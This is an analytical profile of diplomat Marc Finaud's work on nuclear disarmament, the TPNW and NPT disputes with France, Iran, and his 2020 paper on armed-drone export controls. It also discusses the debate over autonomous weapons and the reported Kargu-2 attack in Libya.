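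In 2017, Finaud thought the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons might take less than two years to reach the 50 ratifications it needed. It took just over three, and the treaty came into force in January 2021. He never expected nuclear-armed states to join soon, but he hoped the ban would put pressure on their allies, on countries that let the weapons pass through, and on banks that finance the manufacturers.

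At the NPT review conference in New York on 1 May 2026, France (2026) explained its refusal to join the TPNW. France does not regard the treaty as an effective disarmament measure because no nuclear-armed state belongs to it and it has no credible system of verification. France also said that it is not bound by the treaty and denied that a general legal ban was emerging.

The complaint that no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty is partly circular, because France is one of the states that have stayed out. The complaint about verification is much stronger. Finaud points out that members must keep at least their existing inspections, but these mainly check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The treaty leaves the details of verifying the destruction of an arsenal for later. IDN's action plan for the conference, published by the news agency Pressenza (2026), overstates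 the treaty's legal effect when it says that nuclear powers can no longer legally claim that the NPT legitimises their weapons. A new treaty cannot remove rights from states that have not joined it.

### The dispute with Paris over the NPT

On 7 May 2020, IDN published Finaud's response to the French foreign ministry's talking points (*argumentaire*) on the NPT. The two sides have argued for years about Article VI, which requires the treaty's parties to negotiate on disarmament.

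The French government told a deputy in the Assemblée nationale in 2018 that it fully complied with Article VI. It can point out that France has dismantled its land-based nuclear missiles, its plants for making weapons material and its Pacific test site. In January 2021, in reply to a question from Marilossian (2020), a deputy from the governing party, it added that it was pressing nuclear-armed states to be more open about their arsenals and doctrines. The government also blames other states. Philippe Errera, the ministry's political director, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that Russia's war on Ukraine threatened the foundations of the non-proliferation system, because a nuclear-armed state had attacked one without such weapons.

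Finaud answered in Basel that the duty to negotiate is unconditional, so France cannot wait for a safer world. Article VI also mentions general and complete disarmament, but he reads this as an additional duty rather than a precondition. He noted that France planned to spend €37 billion on its nuclear forces from 2019 to 2025, and that some of the weapons would last until 2080. The court's 1996 opinion supports his argument. ICAN France (2026), the French branch of the campaign behind the TPNW, points out that the judges described a duty to conclude negotiations as well as to start them.

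Finaud is right that Article VI contains no condition about the security environment. But it sets no deadline, and France cannot conclude a treaty alone. France's past cuts were a fairly good defence against the charge of bad faith, but that defence is weaker now that Macron wants more warheads. France told the 2026 conference that it did not seek an arms race or parity with other powers, but Finaud noted that Macron's speech did not contain the word "disarmament".

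### A European deterrent and the end of New START

In the same speech, on 2 March 2026, Macron proposed "forward deterrence". France would hold nuclear exercises with European partners, including Germany and Poland, and could disperse some of its nuclear-capable aircraft abroad. The president would still decide alone whether to use the weapons. Finaud has opposed such ideas since at least February 2020, when he and Grégoire Mallard called a Europeanised French deterrent dangerous and doomed to fail.

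Finaud's main objection to France protecting its European allies with nuclear weapons is that nobody would believe the promise. General Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris, and Finaud asks whether France would sacrifice Paris for Tallinn or Warsaw. Supporters could reply that even a small chance of a French response might make Russia hesitate. Finaud also suggests that the plan violates at least the spirit of the NPT. France answers that it would keep control of all its weapons and so comply with the articles that forbid transfers, which is a good answer on the letter of the treaty. Finaud also expects extra nuclear spending to come at the expense of the conventional forces that Europe lacks, and this worry is harder to dismiss.

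The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired on 5 February 2026 (Basel Peace Office, 2026). Finaud said in 2019 that new talks should also cover warheads in storage, shorter-range weapons and missile defence. IDN repeated this in its 2026 plan and added space systems. A wider agreement would close more loopholes than a simple replacement for the old limits, but it would be much harder to negotiate.

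The plan also includes smaller proposals. France could give up its air-launched weapons. The United States could withdraw its roughly 100 nuclear bombs from Europe if Russia removed its shorter-range weapons from the region. All nuclear powers could promise never to leave a launch decision to artificial intelligence.

### Campaign books

*L'arme nucléaire* (2020) collects Finaud's articles for the general public. Its subtitle translates as "let's eliminate it before it eliminates us". Paul Quilès, the former defence minister who founded IDN, wrote the preface. Finaud directs his appeal especially to young people, who face both climate change and the nuclear threat.

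*Twenty Lies about Nuclear Weapons and How to Respond* appeared in French in October 2024 and in English a month later. Finaud wrote the 76-page French edition with Norlain, Suzor-Weiner and two others. Like his Basel talk, it offers campaigners replies to official arguments. "Lies" is an unfair word for many of these arguments, because a person can be wrong about deterrence and still sincerely believe in it, and some of the disputed claims may be true.

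IDN also wants a national debate on deterrence. In remarks for the *International Day against Nuclear Testing* (2025), Finaud cited the former officers and diplomats on its board as evidence that France has no consensus on the subject. Their presence on a campaign group's board shows that some insiders disagree, but not how common that view is. At the same event, he promoted IDN's proposal for a UN day of remembrance for all victims of nuclear weapons, including victims of tests and accidents.

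### The Middle East and Iran

Finaud has written about a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons since at least 2010. Arab states and Iran want disarmament first, which mainly means that Israel should give up its undeclared nuclear arsenal, while Israel and the United States want peace first. In 2017 Finaud and the German researcher Bernd Kubbig proposed pursuing disarmament and regional security at the same time, with a UN special envoy to manage the process. Finaud also suggested starting with a regional ban on nuclear tests, and he and Kubbig later proposed a zone free of missiles. These steps would require less of Israel at first, but Israel would still have to take part. Israel and the United States have boycotted the UN's annual conference on the zone since it began in 2019.

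Finaud strongly supported the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspections in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In the following years Finaud argued for restoring the deal, often in the Iranian press. In November 2024 he told the Iranian outlet Tabnak that reimposing UN sanctions through the deal's "snapback" procedure would be counterproductive. Britain, France and Germany did so anyway in September 2025. Critics had long objected that the deal did not cover missiles and that important limits would expire.

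Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in 2026. Fayet (2026), in *La non-prolifération nucléaire sous haute tension*, reports that the first campaign badly damaged the programme but the results of the second are uncertain. IDN now accepts that the Iran nuclear deal is dead and recommends it as a model for a new agreement, with a ban on producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium in regions of conflict. The deal restrained Iran while both sides kept to it. A new agreement would also need some protection against another American withdrawal, which even good inspections cannot provide.

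Finaud has also spoken at several seminars that Morocco organised, including in Geneva in 2013 and New York in 2019, in support of its plan for autonomy in Western Sahara. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for the territory, rejects the plan and wants a referendum.

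## Drones, hypersonic missiles and autonomous weapons

Most of Finaud's work on new technology grew out of subjects he already covered. He came to biotechnology through his work on biological weapons, to armed drones through the arms trade, and to hypersonic missiles through nuclear deterrence. He wrote very little about artificial intelligence and seems to have played almost no part in the international talks on autonomous weapons.

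### Computers, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles

The earliest work on technology and security in GCSP's list of Finaud's publications is a 2006 piece on information technology and terrorism. The 2008 book on biosecurity is subtitled "Towards a New Governance Paradigm". In 2010, he and Sunjay Chandiramani published "Safety and Security in the Biotechnological Age".

Biosafety means preventing laboratory accidents, while biosecurity means preventing theft and deliberate misuse. The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, but much of the relevant knowledge is in universities and companies, so a "new governance paradigm" would presumably have to cover them too. Finaud returned to the subject in May 2020 with an article on how COVID-19 relates to biological weapons.

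Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles are just as fast, but they follow a fairly predictable arc. A hypersonic glide vehicle or cruise missile can manoeuvre and flies lower, so ground radars detect it later. President Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons of this kind in March 2018. That August, IDN published Finaud's article on hypersonic missiles and nuclear deterrence, whose title calls the combination "a dangerous game of poker". In November 2021, Finaud wrote a seven-page chapter on the missiles for an IDN collection on new technologies and nuclear strategy, edited by Bernard Norlain.

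The usual worry is that a government with only minutes to react might put its nuclear forces on higher alert or mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Sceptics reply that Russia could already overwhelm American missile defences with ordinary ballistic missiles, so hypersonic missiles change little. Prestige also matters. *Hypersonic Weapons* (2021), a briefing from the French research institute Ifri, described the missiles as new symbols of military power that might revive an arms race. If governments want them partly for prestige, they may pursue them even after proof that they add little to deterrence.

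### The 2020 paper on armed drones

Finaud's most substantial publication on a new weapons technology is *Regulating and Limiting the Proliferation of Armed Drones* (Orozobekova and Finaud, 2020), a GCSP research paper published in August 2020, when he headed the centre's work on arms proliferation. He and Orozobekova asked why export rules were failing to slow the spread of armed drones. Earlier that year, an American drone had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Turkish drones had destroyed dozens of Syrian tanks and other vehicles.

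Finaud was the second author. Cholpon Orozobekova, a researcher at the Bulan Institute for Peace Innovations in Geneva, had already written a master's thesis on the same subject at the city's Graduate Institute. The subtitle of her thesis, *Proliferation of UAVs* (2019), is very close to the title of the later paper. The paper probably grew out of the thesis, and much of the research may well be hers. Finaud's contribution is clearest in the part on the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which draws on an article he had written with Gaurav Sharma about Asian powers that stayed outside the treaty. GCSP's list of his publications does not name Orozobekova as co-author, so anyone relying on it would give him too much credit.

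### The United States, China and Israel

The paper compares the three countries it describes as the largest producers and exporters. Under President Barack Obama, the United States sold armed drones only to governments that met conditions such as lawful use, and Congress often blocked sales. In October 2016, the United States also persuaded 52 other states to sign a declaration on responsible exports, but nobody turned it into detailed rules after Obama left office. The Trump administration loosened the American policy in April 2018, partly to compete with China.

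China sold drones more cheaply and with fewer conditions. It sold only to states and gave priority to those that wanted drones to fight terrorism. As Orozobekova and Finaud point out, these criteria excluded no government. Jordan bought two Chinese CH-4B drones after the United States refused to sell it Predators. Saudi Arabia also bought Chinese drones, and China began developing a production line there for up to 300 more.

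Israel had been in the drone business longest. It used drones for surveillance before the 1973 war and later sold the United States 175 of an upgraded model. By one estimate in the paper, Israel accounted for 41 per cent of the world's drones between 2001 and 2011, although this appears to include unarmed ones. Israel had never reported a drone export to the UN arms register, but researchers can reconstruct some of the trade from buyers' reports. Slovakia, for example, disclosed that it had imported two armed drones from Israel in 2017.

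Orozobekova and Finaud judged the United States the most responsible of the three, because it had sold mainly to allies, and wanted it to set an example. But their evidence shows that an example might achieve little, since American restraint sent customers to China and gave Israeli firms an opening. Restraint would have worked much better if the main competitors had shared it, which is why they put so much emphasis on getting more countries into the control regimes.

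The choice of countries also left out Turkey, which soon became one of the main suppliers of armed drones. The paper's annex describes Turkey as a producer that did not export them, but the country had already sold its Bayraktar TB2 to Qatar and Ukraine.

### Three sets of export rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary group of 35 states, founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should normally refuse to export these, but they have more freedom over smaller systems in Category II.

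A drone's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The paper cites an estimate that smaller drones make up as much as 80 per cent of the market, and warns that one of them could carry a few kilograms of a biological agent. The limits made more sense in the 1980s, when most drones were targets for missile practice or flew short surveillance missions.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, has 42 members and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Every six months members exchange information about arms deliveries to countries outside the group. They have also added to their control lists parts that can convert a crewed aircraft into a drone. But the arrangement has no means of enforcement, and its members do not agree on which buyers are dangerous.

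Only the ATT is legally binding. It does not mention drones, but it covers combat aircraft, which its members must define at least as broadly as the UN register does. The register's definition includes armed drones. Finaud had followed the treaty closely since 2012, before states adopted it. In May 2019 he published "Shooting Oneself in the Foot", an article about President Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the American signature.

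The table shows where the three exporters stood when the paper came out, with China's late accession to the ATT included.

| Exporter | MTCR | ATT | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member since 1987 | Signed in 2013, never ratified, withdrew its signature in 2019 | Member |
| China | Outside; application rejected in 2004 | Joined in July 2020 | Outside |
| Israel | Outside | Signed in 2014, not ratified | Outside |

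According to Orozobekova and Finaud, the share of required annual reports that Arms Trade Treaty members submitted fell from 79 per cent for 2015 to 71 per cent for 2016, 64 per cent for 2017 and 60 per cent for 2018. The treaty's secretariat has no mandate to compare an exporter's figures with an importer's, so even a complete set of reports could contain mistakes or omissions.

Part of this decline may be due to when the reports were counted. According to the paper, only 48 of 89 states (54 per cent) had reported for 2017 by August 2018. The 64 per cent figure therefore presumably includes late reports, and the 2018 figure may also have risen later. Still, a fall of 19 points in three years is too large to dismiss without evidence that many more reports arrived.

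### The case of the CH-5

The paper lists China's CH-5 drone as having a payload of 1,000 kilograms and a range of 10,000 kilometres, which is twice the payload and more than 30 times the range needed for Category I. The drone probably cannot reach both figures on the same flight, but the margin is so wide that this hardly affects its classification.

An MTCR member would have had to start from a strong presumption against selling the CH-5, but China was not a member. It had informally agreed to follow the regime's original 1987 rules, though not the later revisions, and considered the rules suitable for missiles rather than drones. The original rules already covered large drones, so China's promise arguably applied to the CH-5, but the promise was voluntary and unenforceable.

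China did not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement either, and membership would have required it only to share information about sales. It did not join the ATT until July 2020, so before then the treaty did not oblige it to assess whether a buyer might use the drone for serious abuses. That left the UN register, to which states report voluntarily. China's report for 2017 listed no armed drones, although China was by then exporting them to many countries.

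The paper is inconsistent about whether China had actually sold the CH-5. The main text quotes a 2018 study by the American research organisation RAND Corporation that found no official sales, but the annex lists the CH-5 among the models China had exported. The example shows that none of the regimes would have stopped a sale, but it leaves open whether one took place.

### Recommendations and later changes

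Orozobekova and Finaud made six recommendations:

1. ATT members and UN bodies should press the main drone producers to join the treaty, with regional meetings to ease their suspicions.
2. MTCR members should revise their rules to cover the most lethal armed drones, and discuss the changes with likely buyers. They could start with the 140 states that subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles.
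3. The MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement should align their memberships, then approach countries outside both, such as China, Iran and Israel.
4. Exporting states, led by the United States, should persuade others to accept new standards.
5. Governments should bring China into negotiations on joining the ATT and the other regimes.
6. The 2016 declaration should become the basis for international standards, beginning with a high-level meeting.

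Several of these recommendations amount to asking reluctant countries to join for little in return. The paper mentions transparency and a better reputation, but China's sales had grown without either. The second recommendation is more promising because it includes buyers. A country worried about a neighbour's drones has a reason to want limits, even if it makes no drones itself.

China joined the ATT on 6 July 2020, five weeks before the paper was published. An endnote records this, but the main text still describes China as a non-signatory and recommends persuading it to join. The paper's prediction that Chinese membership would allow states to control the market in armed drones was too optimistic. China must now assess the risks of exporting a CH-5 drone and report the sale, but the treaty does not ban large drones and leaves the decision to the exporter. Other governments can cite the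 treaty when they object to a bad sale, but they still cannot stop it.

American policy went against the paper's advice. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, even if they could carry a heavy load over a long distance. The paper does not discuss this change. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further by deciding to review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft. The CH-5 is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft, so it would also escape the strictest controls under the 2020 interpretation, which leaves the United States little ground to object if China sells it on those terms.

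Wider membership of the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement would have made no difference to Turkey's successful drone exports, because Turkey already belongs to both. Its TB2 drone carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the MTCR's Category I threshold. Many of the drones in the war in Ukraine are smaller still, and soldiers often build them from civilian parts that are very hard to control.

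### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The drone paper mentions artificial intelligence only once, in its introduction, which describes Turkey's Songar, a drone with a machine gun or grenade launcher, as "controlled by artificial intelligence" and capable of operating in swarms. That phrase could mean anything from steadying the gun to choosing whom to shoot. The paper's recommendations concern who may buy armed drones, and none of them limits what a drone may do without an operator.

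Controlling drone exports and controlling autonomous weapons are separate problems. The crew of an American Reaper drone may be thousands of kilometres away, but people still choose the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A government could therefore follow every export rule in the paper and still use a weapon that nobody was supervising.

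States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2023 CCW members asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Like the Conference on Disarmament, the group decides by consensus.

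Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, and the United Nations' *Systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* (2024) summarises the replies. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that talks in New York must not become a parallel process at the expense of the expert group, and predicted that Russia would use them as a pretext to paralyse the group further.

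This fear is reasonable, but Russia can block the group whether or not other talks take place. Landmine campaigners turned to separate talks after the CCW produced only limited restrictions on mines in 1996.

Finaud appears to have had little to do with these talks. No title in GCSP's list of his publications refers to the CCW or to autonomous weapons. "Can Autonomy Fulfil the Right to Self-Determination?" (2010) and "Autonomy: The Key to Many Conflicts" (2014) are about regional self-government. He may have discussed autonomous weapons in a July 2018 article for IDN on the UN Secretary-General's new disarmament agenda, which covered them among many other subjects. GCSP's statement and submission on autonomous weapons date from 2024, after Finaud had left the staff, and name other people.

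### The reported attack in Libya

GCSP's list of Finaud's media interviews and citations includes an article by Simon Petite in the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* on 2 June 2021. Its title asks whether killer robots had claimed their first victims in Libya. The question arose from a report by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo. The panel described how Turkish technology helped the government in Tripoli defeat General Khalifa Haftar's forces in western Libya in 2020. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that can circle over an area before diving onto a target and exploding.

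Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by reporting that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers. It added that this would probably be the first known killing by such a weapon "if confirmed". The article quoted the panel as writing that the drone may have "hunted down and ... engaged" retreating troops. The ellipsis replaces "remotely", a word that leaves open the possibility that an operator was in control.

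The panel's report classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and stated that such systems could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the drone had attacked in this way or killed anyone. Extracts in the ICRC teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* mention "significant casualties", but in context this seems to mean losses of Haftar's air-defence systems rather than of people.

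UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* noted that the panel had provided little technical detail. It concluded that the drones could probably tell people from cars and buildings but could not set priorities or make legal judgements. It placed them somewhere between killer robots and "dumb weapons" because people had programmed the mission. The French military website Theatrum Belli found no evidence that drones had attacked autonomously, and argued that the technology did not yet allow it.

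That last argument depends on a strict definition of autonomy. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, can already search for an enemy radar and dive onto it without an operator choosing the target. Recognising a radar signal is far easier than telling a soldier from a civilian, but an army can still attack with a weapon that does the harder task badly. Whether or not the Kargu-2 chose any targets itself, the panel found that supplying it to Libya breached the UN arms embargo, a more familiar problem in Finaud's field.
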